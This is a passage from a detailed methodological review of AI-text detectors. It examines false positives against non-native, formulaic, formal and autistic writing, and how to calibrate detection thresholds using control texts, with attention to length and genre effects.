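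Other researchers do find differences between groups. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on Russian texts, cites a 2026 evaluation by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled English learners' essays as machine-written more often. It also warns against looking for inequality only in writers' attributes, such as first language, when the conditions in which they wrote may differ too.

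Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, dealt with this better by using essays that all answered the same two questions. The essays came from 2,569 people, mostly Asian learners of English, and from 12 freely available language models imitating writers of different backgrounds. They then tested nine free detectors, each set to a 5% false-positive rate. The writer's language proficiency, and whether English is a native, second or foreign language in their country, affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors.

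The result is hard for an auditor to use because accuracy combines two kinds of error. A detector could be less accurate for learners because it wrongly flags more of their essays or because it misses more AI essays that imitate them, and only the first is unfair to anyone. The comparison group was also small. Its 73 native speakers contributed 146 essays, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about seven of those essays.

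### Edited manuscripts

*Style as a Confound* compares the same text before and after editing, rather than texts by different people. Its 135,389 pairs of documents come from Wordvice, a company that edits English for non-native speakers, and native-speaking editors made the edits between 2018 and 2025. Because the topic and author are the same within each pair, any change in a detector's score comes from the editing. Editors had to preserve the meaning, and the company let them use AI only to check for mechanical errors. The median document was 950 words long, and the characters deleted and added came to a median of 17.5% of the original length.

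The researchers ran 13 free detectors. Their main results are for documents from 2018 to 2022, before AI writing was common:

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
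| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Most of the range from 0% to 100% probably reflects the thresholds rather than the writers. The detectors return numbers on different scales, so the researchers converted each one to a score between 0 and 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, this meant flagging any text with a log-perplexity below 5. In the Czech researchers' measurements, the American eighth-graders' essays averaged 2.99 and the TOEFL essays 2.50. The two studies may have used different reference models, but at that threshold the detector would flag nearly everyone.

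Tests on general writing show the same pattern. Li and Wan reproduce figures from RAID, a large public benchmark, in which GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and Binoculars flagged none. RoBERTa, the old OpenAI detector, is an exception. It flagged only 6.6% of RAID's human texts at the same threshold, so something else probably explains its 93.1% rate on the manuscripts.

Even the finding of zero false positives for Binoculars needs checking. *Style as a Confound* uses a formula that gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio, but the original Binoculars treats a low ratio as a sign of machine-written text. Unless the researchers inverted the ratio before converting it to a score, they did not measure Binoculars' false positives.

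The changes after editing are more informative than the absolute rates. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which both use the probabilities a language model assigns to words, flagged more documents after editing. The Czech study would lead us to expect this, since editors remove mistakes that make a text less predictable. But MAGE, a classifier trained on the output of many language models, flagged less than half as many documents after editing. It seems to misclassify unpolished English as machine text. The more an editor changed a document, the further its MAGE score fell, by an average of 0.03 in the least-edited fifth of documents and 0.21 in the most-edited fifth.

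So two people could run different detectors on the same human-written manuscript and disagree about whether paying for an editor made it look more like AI writing. Most of the effects are modest, though, and only seven of the 13 detectors reached the usual threshold for a practically significant change. The researchers are wrong to say that the change in a detector's false-positive rate doesn't depend on where they set its threshold, because a detector that already flags 99.8% of the originals has almost no room to flag more.

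In the paper's full results, MAGE flagged 21.9% of the unedited manuscripts submitted in 2018–2022 and 10.1% of those submitted in 2023–2025, and the effect of editing was about three-quarters smaller in the later period. (The main table gives 16.7% for the earlier period, without explaining the difference.) Customers may have been using ChatGPT to smooth their English before sending manuscripts to the editors, which is another reason to use only control texts from before its release.

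The study can't show whether detectors are biased against non-native writers, because it included no native writers for comparison. It tested no commercial detectors. It also included no AI-written texts, so the researchers couldn't measure how many each detector would catch at a more sensible threshold. About 38% of the orders were for admission documents, which makes the collection less academic than the paper's title suggests. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in showing that a flag on an edited text doesn't prove AI use.

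### One author's papers

A July 2026 case study is closer to the situation of an accused researcher. Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, analysed the papers of a single second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. They looked for five features that they associate with predictable writing: low perplexity, little variation in perplexity, many formulaic phrases, constant formality and low lexical diversity. They also wrote two simple simulated detectors. The first flagged the 62% of manuscripts in which the features were frequent, and the second flagged the 38% in which at least three of the five occurred together.

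These percentages aren't false-positive rates for any real product, as Za'rour and Altakhaineh acknowledge. They chose the author because of the earlier flags, so high percentages were expected, and they included no native-speaking author for comparison. The study does offer a plausible account of why academic prose in a second language might look predictable, since learners often pick up the conventional phrases of their field and stick to them.

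One of the five features, lexical diversity, may be out of date. In the test by Shan and colleagues, texts from recent models had much higher lexical diversity than human ones. A detector trained on output from these models would count a narrow vocabulary as evidence of human writing. This could partly explain why the bias has shrunk since 2023.

### What commercial detectors do now

Few published tests of commercial detectors separate writers by first language, and the vendors ran most of them.

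| Detector | Texts | Non-native writers flagged | Native writers flagged | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors of early 2023, average | TOEFL essays and US eighth-graders | 61.3% | 5.1% | Liang and colleagues |
| Plagramme, 2025 | The same essays | 23.1% | 0% | Al Ali and colleagues |
| Turnitin | Public essays of 300 words or more | 1.4% | 1.3% | Turnitin |
| Pangram, April 2025 | The same public sources | 0.02% | 0.00% | Pangram |
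| GPTZero | The TOEFL essays | 1.1% | not given | GPTZero |

Plagramme shows the clearest remaining bias in English. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the 88 by American pupils. That is better than in 2023, when even the best detector flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but it's still far too many. Plagramme's scores had practically no correlation with perplexity on these essays, so perplexity doesn't explain the bias. The researchers don't know the cause, and age, task or length could all be involved. They play this result down a little by concluding that commercial detectors work without bias, which is true only of their Czech texts.

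Turnitin drew up to 2,000 essays for each group from public collections and found no significant difference between native and non-native writers. If both groups had the full 2,000, the standard formula gives a 95% interval for the gap:

(1.4% − 1.3%) ± 1.96 × √(0.014 × 0.986 / 2,000 + 0.013 × 0.987 / 2,000)

The plausible gap between native and non-native writers runs from about −0.6 to +0.8 percentage points, so the test rules out a large bias but not a small one. The result covers only essays of at least 300 words. In shorter essays, the gap was larger and the error rate was significantly above Turnitin's 1% target. Turnitin had already stopped scoring such short texts.

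Emi's test of Pangram is the largest. It covers 25,021 texts by English learners from four public collections, none of which Pangram used for training. Pangram wrongly flagged eight texts, or 0.032%. Emi calls this "not significantly higher" than the company's general rate of 0.01%. At that rate, we would expect two or three errors, and the chance of eight or more is about 0.4% if the errors are independent. They may cluster, since some learners wrote several of the texts, but the data suggest that Pangram's rate was somewhat higher for learners, though still very low at about one text in 3,000.

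The perfect score on Liang's 91 essays adds little evidence, because zero errors in 91 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.2%. The essays are also famous, so any vendor that wants to look fair has had a reason to classify them correctly since 2023. The same caution applies to GPTZero's 1.1%, which is a single essay. Emi, who works for a competitor, points out that GPTZero marked another 6.6% as possible AI content.

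Pangram attributes its results to its training data. The company includes English from informal sources and foreign websites, trains on many other languages, and asks models to write some AI examples in the style of a non-native speaker. If the human and AI examples both contain learner-like English, the classifier can't use it to tell the two apart. The explanation fits what Jiang and colleagues found, though only the company can check it.

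Some indirect evidence comes from outside the company. Pangram flagged none of the untouched peer reviews that Saha and colleagues collected from machine-learning conferences. Reviewers for these conferences come from all over the world, so a strong bias against non-native writers would probably have shown up.

None of these tests covers Pangram 4 or the 2026 versions of GPTZero, and none compares full-length papers by native and non-native researchers on a commercial detector. The evidence on the free detectors is either old or confounded by badly set thresholds. An auditor who needs to know whether a particular detector is biased against non-native writers on a particular kind of writing has to measure it.

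### Running the check

Checking for this bias works like measuring any other false-positive rate, except that the auditor needs control texts from both groups and has to know which writers belong to which. A writer's workplace is a poor guide. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticised a study of letters to a dermatology journal for treating authors at US institutions as native speakers, since many of them grew up or trained elsewhere. Misclassifying writers this way makes the bias look smaller. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4% of non-native writers and no native ones. If 30% of the supposedly native group are in fact non-native, the auditor will measure a rate of 1.2% for that group, and the gap will shrink from 4 points to 2.8. An admissions office can use applicants' language-test records instead, and a journal could ask its past authors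 whether they are native speakers.

The two groups should have written for the same task, at about the same length and in the same period. The non-native writers should also be as proficient as the people under audit, because the Czech results changed a great deal between ordinary and advanced learners. For example, essays by intermediate students are a poor substitute for papers by a chemist who has already published many in English.

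Invisible formatting can distort a test for bias. The first version of the RobeCzech detector flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's, which looked like bias against the learners. Al Ali and colleagues then noticed that the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which were missing from all the other texts. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the share of children's essays flagged rose to 57.6%, and the detector appeared biased against the children instead. Converting both groups to plain text with the same software would have prevented this error.

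A simple test shows whether a difference could be chance. With equally many texts from each group and an unbiased detector, each false flag is as likely to hit one group as the other. If there are k flags and all of them fall on non-native writers, the probability of that happening by chance is

(1/2)^k

If a detector is unbiased and an audit has equal numbers of native and non-native texts, the chance that all the flags fall on non-native writers is 6% with four flags and 3% with five. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of non-native writers and almost no native ones would produce five flags in about 250 non-native texts. At a rate of 0.1%, five flags would take about 5,000 texts. A small audit can therefore catch a bias like Plagramme's on the TOEFL essays, but only a very large one could confirm a bias as small as Pangram's appears to be. An auditor who finds no flags in 300 texts per group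 should report that the rate for non-native writers is probably below 1%, rather than that the detector is unbiased.

Finally, the auditor should separate the detector's errors from differences in how people use AI. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), two of whom had worked on the dermatology study, report in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* that detectors marked 75% to 85% of the letters as AI-generated after an AI had polished them for readability. The detectors had classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human-written. It made no difference whether the authors were American or came from one of three Asian countries. Among writers who polish with AI, non-native writers are therefore no more likely to be flagged than native writers, but more non-native writers have a reason to polish. Where the rules allow polishing, these flags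 will fall mostly on non-native writers even if the detector treats both groups alike.

Emi mentions another way an unbiased detector can produce unfair results. A teacher who suspects foreign students of cheating may scan only their essays, and then every false positive will be a foreign student's essay. So the auditor has to run the detector on everyone's texts or on a random sample.

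## Checking for bias against formulaic, formal and autistic writing

A detector can treat native and non-native writers alike and still flag people for the kind of text they write, as happened with the Czech thesis abstracts. An auditor who finds this bias needs to know its cause, because the remedy depends on it.

### Why human text can look machine-made

| Cause | Example | Detectors most at risk |
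|---|---|---|
| Convention makes the wording predictable | Contract clauses, clinical notes | Those that use raw perplexity |
| A language model has memorised the text | The US Constitution | Those that use perplexity, including Binoculars |
| The detector's training data held little human text of that kind | Czech thesis abstracts | Trained classifiers |

Convention and memorisation are easy to confuse, since both lower perplexity. Binoculars copes better with convention, because it divides the surprise of the actual words by the average surprise to be expected at that point. Two invented cases show the difference (using natural logarithms, and assuming that its two models agree):

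- At some point in a contract, four phrases are equally likely. The one on the page has a surprise of −ln 0.25 = 1.39. The average surprise is also 1.39, so the ratio is 1, which is typical of human writing.
- In a memorised text, the models give the next word a probability of 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 evenly over ten words. The word on the page has a surprise of 0.11, but the average is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.56. The ratio is about 0.2, which looks very much like a machine.

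This is why the Constitution got the most machine-like score of the famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested. They point out that flagging memorised text can be useful, for instance when checking for plagiarism. But perplexity can't distinguish a text that a model wrote from one it was trained on. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proposes the same test, perplexity below a threshold, for detecting both.

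Many audits cover documents that quote statutes or scripture at length, and those passages could lower a document's perplexity. This risk is mostly confined to free detectors. The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* that GPTZero, which made perplexity famous, says it abandoned the method in autumn 2023.

Good detectors can handle conventional writing. Résumés are among the most formulaic everyday documents, and the commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested hardly ever flagged them. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran several detectors on its own announcements, obituaries and newsletters. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that, for an announcement about Louise Erdrich's Pulitzer Prize, one detector returned 100%, another 76% and the other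 three 0%. All five scored the same text, so the choice of detector mattered more than the genre.

### A classifier that had never seen a template

To test how well a classifier performs on unfamiliar writing, a researcher can hold out a genre, which means removing every text of that genre from the training data and then testing on it. An auditor who runs a commercial detector on a genre such as planning applications may unknowingly be testing it on writing that was absent from its training data.

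For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, the independent researcher Stanislav Kirichenko collected 803 Russian texts that people had published before 2022, including scientific papers, news, translations, free-form prose and template-based marketing copy written for search engines (SEO). Kirichenko also had four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, write 1,079 texts. The study's classifier combined 22 style features similarly to the one by Shan and colleagues. It is much simpler than Pangram or GPTZero, so its error rates don't apply to them.

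Kirichenko trained and tested the detector 18 times, holding out a different part of the data each time. Seven runs held out a genre, four a model and three a type of prompt. The other four held out a topic, a period, a group of authors and a group of sources. The median false-positive rate was 3.8%. The rate was below 10% in 17 of the 18 runs, but it reached 31% (95% interval 22% to 40%) when Kirichenko held out the SEO texts.

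| Human texts | Number | Median rate over the runs that tested them | SEO held out | Free-form prose held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 167 | 6.6% | 52.1% | 8.4% |
| Translations | 73 | 3.4% | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| News | 152 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| SEO texts | 231 | 2.6% | 37.7% | in training |
| Free-form prose | 180 | 6.4% | in training | 12.8% |
| All tested | | 3.8% | 31.0% | 9.3% |

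The classifier flagged 52% of the scientific papers, which Kirichenko labels "formal register", as machine-made when its human training set lacked the SEO texts, and 6.6% when it included them. It never trained on scientific papers, news or translations in any of the runs, so unfamiliarity with the genre doesn't explain the difference. Without the SEO texts, the human training set contained only 180 pieces of free-form prose and no examples of people writing to a template. So a detector may not need training texts from an auditor's exact genre, provided that it has seen people write to some kind of formula.

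The 31% is also sensitive to how the classifier was tuned. Kirichenko found and corrected a flaw in the tuning procedure, and the correction alone raised the rate for this run by 23 points, because the flawed version had happened to pick a setting that suited the test. The 18 runs are also not independent tests, since most of them reuse the same human texts. The runs that held out news, science and translations are identical because the classifier never trained on any of those genres.

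Formality and genre can't be separated in this corpus either, because every text labeled formal is a scientific paper. No website supplied both human and machine texts. Kirichenko gave a classifier only the name of each text's source, and in a typical run it ranked the human and machine texts perfectly. It also flagged every human text from sources missing from its training data. Some of the main classifier's accuracy may therefore come from traces of where a text was published.

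In an early version of the corpus, careless text extraction duplicated sentences in some articles from the news site Lenta. The classifier flagged all 28 of the articles with heavy repetition and none of the other 32. Someone who hadn't looked at the files might have reported this as a bias against news writing.

Kirichenko's main experiment tested whether strict instructions make a text look more machine-made when its origin stays the same. Each model wrote on the same 45 tasks, once from a neutral brief and once from a strict editorial brief. Kirichenko scored the results in four ways. On a hand-built style index from 0 to 100, the strict brief raised the score by 3.3 points on average. The increase came entirely from formatting features, while wording features slightly lowered the score. The texts' predictability under a Russian language model barely changed.

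The effect was small, and because all of these texts were machine-written, it doesn't show how a strict template affects a person's prose. It does suggest checking layout before blaming formal vocabulary. Kirichenko discloses that he designed the index and owns the software behind it.

### Academic abstracts

Abstracts are short, formal and full of stock phrases, so they should be hard for detectors to classify correctly. Free detectors gave very different results on the manuscripts in *Style as a Confound*, probably because their thresholds were badly set. But neither Pangram 3.2 nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected from 2013–2015.

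Karr and colleagues nevertheless warn institutions to "expect higher rates in non-STEM prose". They base this on 2023–2025 abstracts, which the detectors flagged much more often in political science and theology than in chemistry. The table compares those rates with the rates for the older abstracts and includes upper limits calculated by the formula for zero errors.

| Field | Flagged by either detector, 2013–15 | Upper limit (95%) | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
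|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0 of 84 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 0 of 70 | 4.2% | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 0 of 78 | 3.8% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 0 of 74 | 4.0% | 26.6% | 15.2% |

If the detectors were reacting to theologians' conventional prose, they should have flagged the older abstracts too. A false-positive rate of at most 4% can't explain a flag rate of 27%, unless theologians have changed how they write by hand since 2015. Some may have, by picking up phrases from AI text, but the simpler explanation is that some used a model. Karr and colleagues say that the recent flags aren't confirmed false positives.

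They also report that scores rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary (correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35) and fall with the share of numbers and symbols. This is weak evidence of a bias against formal writing, because the calculation mixes original abstracts with versions that Gemini had rewritten. If Gemini tends to use longer words, the correlation would appear even if word length had no effect on the detectors' scores. A proper test would use only the 306 older abstracts.

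Karr and colleagues also used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, as a detector, and it wrongly flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013–2015 as AI-written. General-purpose models can judge prose well, as Gemini 4 Carbon has shown, but that evidently doesn't hold for every model and prompt. A journal editor who pastes an abstract into a cheap chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it may get an answer little more reliable than a coin toss.

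Detectors may also misjudge literature reviews, which summarise one paper after another in similar sentences. None of these studies gives an error rate for literature reviews or methods sections. The clean results on abstracts are reassuring, but an auditor scoring papers section by section needs controls from the same sections.

### Forty-four percent of *Moby-Dick*

Brinsa reports that Pangram classed 44% of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851) as AI. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this, because Pangram is a trained classifier that doesn't rely on perplexity. As Brinsa argues, if its human training examples included Melville's prose, the book should have been easier to recognise as human.

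The 44% is Brinsa's own total. Pangram couldn't scan the whole novel at once, so his team cut it into blocks, scanned them separately and added up the results. He acknowledges that the block size, the boundaries and the method of adding all affect the number. Before using it, an auditor would need to know these details, the Pangram version, and whether partly flagged blocks counted. Whether they count can change the result a great deal, as the admissions essays showed.

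Larger tests don't support Brinsa's figure. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 1,000 excerpts from older novels. If Brinsa's figure held for older fiction generally, Pangram would have flagged about 440. It also flagged none of the modern fiction in Epoch AI's test. Brinsa's blocks all come from one author, so their errors aren't independent.

*Moby-Dick* may still be a real exception. It mixes sermons, stage directions and a mock treatise on whales, and an average over a thousand excerpts could hide one unusual book. Since the novel is out of copyright, anyone can repeat the scan with the current version and a fixed block length. Until someone does, the 44% is a reason to test nineteenth-century prose but a poor estimate of the error rate on it.

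Brinsa also wrote a new passage himself, using only Grammarly to fix typos and punctuation, and Pangram scored it 100% AI. This is more worrying than the result for the novel because it is closer to the cases in which people are usually accused of using AI. But it is only one text, and when Saha and colleagues corrected 100 reviews with Grammarly, Pangram labelled none of them as AI.

### Autistic writing

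Autistic people have reported that readers and detectors mistake their writing for AI output. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) mentions a professor accused of using AI to write emails and a student who described her own style as "formulaic". Diagnostic guides describe autistic language as formal, rigid and repetitive, which is also how people often describe chatbots. Other research finds autistic language unusually inventive, with odd phrasings and made-up words, which should make it harder for a model to predict.

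Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, one group from 13 forums for autistic people and the other from 12 general forums where people also write long personal posts. They kept one post per user, dropped posts under 1,000 characters, and removed anyone from the general group who had also posted in the autism forums. They then ran the posts through the detector that OpenAI had released in 2019 to identify text written by GPT-2.

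| Posts tested | Number | Flagged, autism forums | Flagged, general forums | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full posts (cut at 480 tokens) | 59,947 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.25 |
| First 300 words of longer posts | 33,216 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.50 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a flag in the two groups after allowing for features such as sentence length, perplexity and whether the post dates from after 2019. The second test equalised post length, because posts in the autism forums were shorter and the detector flagged short posts more often. The gap then grew slightly. Both gaps are statistically significant but small in absolute terms, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

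Predictability doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the posts from the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher. Liang and colleagues' explanation for non-native writers therefore doesn't seem to apply here, and Chambers and Kelley don't offer a firm alternative.

The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, which is a rough guide. Relatives of autistic people post in the autism forums, and plenty of autistic people, many of them undiagnosed, post elsewhere. Mixing the groups this way usually makes a real difference look smaller, so Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger. That would follow if the groups differed only in autism, but they also wrote about different subjects, and a detector that reacts to subject would produce its own gap, which could run in either direction. Some of the posts date from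 after ChatGPT's release and may be AI-written, although a detector built for GPT-2 would probably miss most text from newer models.

The result is hard to apply today mainly because the detector was built for GPT-2. Its gap of half a percentage point is very weak evidence about Pangram or GPTZero, which might have a smaller bias, a larger one or none.

There doesn't seem to be a published test of any current commercial detector on autistic writers. The website GradPilot states in *AI Detectors Flag Autistic and ADHD Writers* that nobody has published a false-positive rate for neurodivergent writers. Chambers and Kelley did publish such figures, but the claim appears to be right about the detectors that institutions now buy.

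Relying on human readers instead of detectors wouldn't necessarily protect autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley describe an admissions officer whose personal checklist for spotting AI essays closely matched published descriptions of autistic storytelling. Researchers could test human readers and current detectors on the same essays, ideally written by autistic volunteers with confirmed diagnoses and by a comparison group writing on the same subjects. The study would have to be large because the best current detectors flag few human-written texts.

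### Text types to sample separately

Each type of text needs its own count of false positives, and small samples are risky even then. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screened whole collections of text for AI contamination, treating legal, clinical and source-code text as separate domains. A simple threshold flagged clean collections at four times the intended rate until the researchers used a more careful method suited to small samples.

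From the material under audit, the auditor should separate out any of these types that occur in it:

- abstracts, sorted by field and kept apart from the body of the paper
- literature reviews and methods sections
- legal, clinical and regulatory documents, and source code if the audit includes it
- forms, marketing copy and web pages that follow a template
- announcements, obituaries and newsletters
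- translations that people made without AI
- documents with long quotations, scored with and without the quoted passages
- fiction, and prose from before the twentieth century
- texts under about 300 words
- older work by autistic writers who volunteer it, matched by task and length with work by other people

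## Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

A detector's threshold determines how many innocent writers it flags. Anyone who runs a free detector has to set one. Users of commercial detectors usually accept the vendor's default, but they can calibrate their own threshold if the product returns a score.

### Placing the threshold

Calibration needs only control texts and a target false-positive rate. The target is a policy choice, which Jabarian and Imas call a "policy cap". The usual method, given in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), is to score the control texts, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and multiply the number of texts by the target rate, rounding down. The result is the number of control texts that may score above the threshold. With 1,000 old grant applications and a target of 1%, ten may score above it, so the threshold is the 990th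 score.

This recipe slightly overshoots the target. If a person wrote the text under audit, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 1,001 places in a ranking that includes it. It exceeds the 990th control score if it lands in the top eleven, so the expected false-positive rate is 11/1,001, or 1.1%. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, correct for this by counting the audited text too:

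p = (1 + number of control texts that score at least as high) / (number of control texts + 1)

They flag the text if p is no higher than the target. In the example, this moves the threshold up one place to the 991st score, and the expected false positive rate falls to 10/1,001, just under 1%. Statisticians call this conformal calibration. It works for any distribution of scores, as long as the human texts under audit resemble the control texts as closely as the control texts resemble each other.

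By this formula, a 1% target needs at least 99 control texts and a 0.1% target at least 999. With 98 texts, p can't fall below 1/99, which is more than 1%, so a detector with a 1% target would never flag anything.

An auditor should collect far more than the minimum, because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring control texts. Janga and Zhan simulated this by calibrating to 1% on 200 different random samples of each size:

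| Control texts | False-positive rates in 95% of the samples | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02–3.71% | 0.93% |
| 200 | 0.09–2.40% | 0.94% |
| 500 | 0.28–2.15% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.52–1.78% | 1.03% |
| 2,000 | 0.64–1.37% | 1.00% |

The average false-positive rate is about right at every sample size, but an auditor calibrates only once and could get any rate in the range. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI ideas in long documents, sets a threshold only if at least 25 human texts are expected to score above it. That takes 2,500 human texts for a 1% target and 25,000 for 0.1%. With 25 texts above the threshold, the true rate will usually be within about 40% of the target.

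A threshold also applies only to the exact version of the detector it was set for. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models, and *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social-media posts about disasters, uses the published Binoculars threshold only with the pair of Falcon models it came from. Setting a new threshold doesn't always make a changed detector work well. When Cui and colleagues replaced the Falcon models with a pair from Google's newer Gemma 4 family and recalibrated to 0.1%, Binoculars caught 1.3% of AI texts, down from 50.5%.

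### Short texts

Many free detectors calculate a value for each token (a word or part of a word) and average the values. An average of a few values varies more than an average of many, just as ten coin tosses come up 70% heads far more often than a thousand do. The scores of human-written texts therefore spread out as the texts get shorter, and more of them cross a fixed threshold.

Janga and Zhan work out the size of the effect. The spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. If a threshold flags 1% of 200-token human texts, and the scores follow a bell curve, it lies 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. At 50 tokens the standard deviation is twice as large, so the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it. For any length n:

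false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(n / 200))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The formula closely matches simulated scores:

| Length in tokens | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| 20 | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 30.1% | 29.5% |

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* that token scores fluctuate most at the beginning of a text, and the beginning makes up most of a short text.

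Real detectors can fail in either direction. Janga and Zhan tested three free detection methods on passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and on AI passages by two small open models. The table gives results for two of the methods at a 5% target. The false-positive figures use the 200-token threshold at every length, while the sensitivity figures use a threshold calibrated separately for each length.

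| Tokens | Binoculars: human texts flagged, one threshold | Log-likelihood: human texts flagged, one threshold | Binoculars: AI texts caught, separate thresholds | Log-likelihood: AI texts caught, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Log-likelihood measures only how predictable the words are. In a short passage the scoring model has little context, so each word is harder to predict and human passages score as even more human. The average human score fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. This drop outweighed the wider spread, so the threshold became too strict rather than too loose. On Binoculars, human texts average about 0.90 at every length, so only the wider spread matters.

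Some of the increase for Binoculars may come from subject matter rather than length. Only 102 of the news articles were 200 tokens long, so news made up 2.5% of the passages used to set the threshold but a third of the shorter passages. That could explain why Binoculars flagged 19.1% of human texts at 100 tokens, when the formula predicts about 12%.

The remedy is to calibrate separately by length. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) does this in length intervals of equal width, 100 tokens by default. Janga and Zhan show that this is too wide for short texts. With a single threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the 10-token human texts and 1.4% of the 100-token ones. With a separate threshold for each length, the false-positive rate averaged between 4.9% and 5.0% at every length, although an individual calibration could miss the target by about 1.7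 points.

Narrow intervals need many more control texts. When Cui and colleagues tried 100-token intervals with a target false positive rate of 0.1%, most intervals contained fewer than the required 999 human texts, so the detector never flagged anything in them.

A correct false-positive rate doesn't make a detector useful. At 10 tokens, log-likelihood caught 3.7% of AI texts while flagging about 5% of human ones, which is worse than flagging texts at random. Janga and Zhan therefore measure sensitivity at each text length. If even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval falls below a chosen minimum, the system reports that the text is too short to judge. With a minimum of 80%, the system gave no verdict at any length they tested. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. The rule is lenient because it uses the upper end of the interval, so an auditor whose verdicts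 could harm somebody might require the lower end to meet the minimum instead.

They also estimate how long a text would have to be. At 200 tokens, the human and AI log-likelihood scores had standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.46, and their averages were 0.46 apart. The length needed to catch 80% of AI texts with 5% false positives is then:

200 × ((1.64 × 0.42 + 0.84 × 0.46) / 0.46)² ≈ 1,100 tokens

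The 1.64 is for the 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 is for the 80% sensitivity. A detector with half the gap between its averages needs four times as much text, because the gap is squared, and changing the threshold can't make up for that. Commercial classifiers separate short texts much better than these free methods, but they also have limits. Pangram, for example, doesn't classify texts of fewer than 50 words.

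### Different kinds of writing

A threshold that meets its target overall can miss it badly for particular kinds of text. In Janga and Zhan's test, the log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages flagged 4.9% of human texts, against a target of 5%. But it flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and only 0.8% of the news passages.

A threshold can also give a different false positive rate when it is moved to a new collection of texts. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, set the thresholds of eight detectors for 5% false positives on one benchmark and kept them fixed on another, where the rates ranged from 3.9% to 30.2%. Their own detector never went above 7% on any of their three benchmarks, so some detectors transfer much better than others, and a test on a single benchmark can't show which ones do.

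Cui and colleagues designed NormDetect for a website whose sections contain different kinds of writing. They used eight sections of the RAID benchmark and calibrated every detector to a 0.1% false-positive rate on the same 3,000 human texts, 375 from each section. They then counted how many of 7,521 other human texts each detector flagged. Binoculars and NormDetect scored texts after a cleaning step that replaces look-alike letters and removes invisible characters.

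| Section | Human texts | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | DeBERTa-v3 | NormDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Books | 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| News | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poetry | 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reddit | 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Reviews | 521 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wikipedia | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All human texts flagged | 7,521 | 7 | 21 | 7 | 8 |
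| AI texts caught | | 50.5% | 60.3% | 82.8% | 55.5% |

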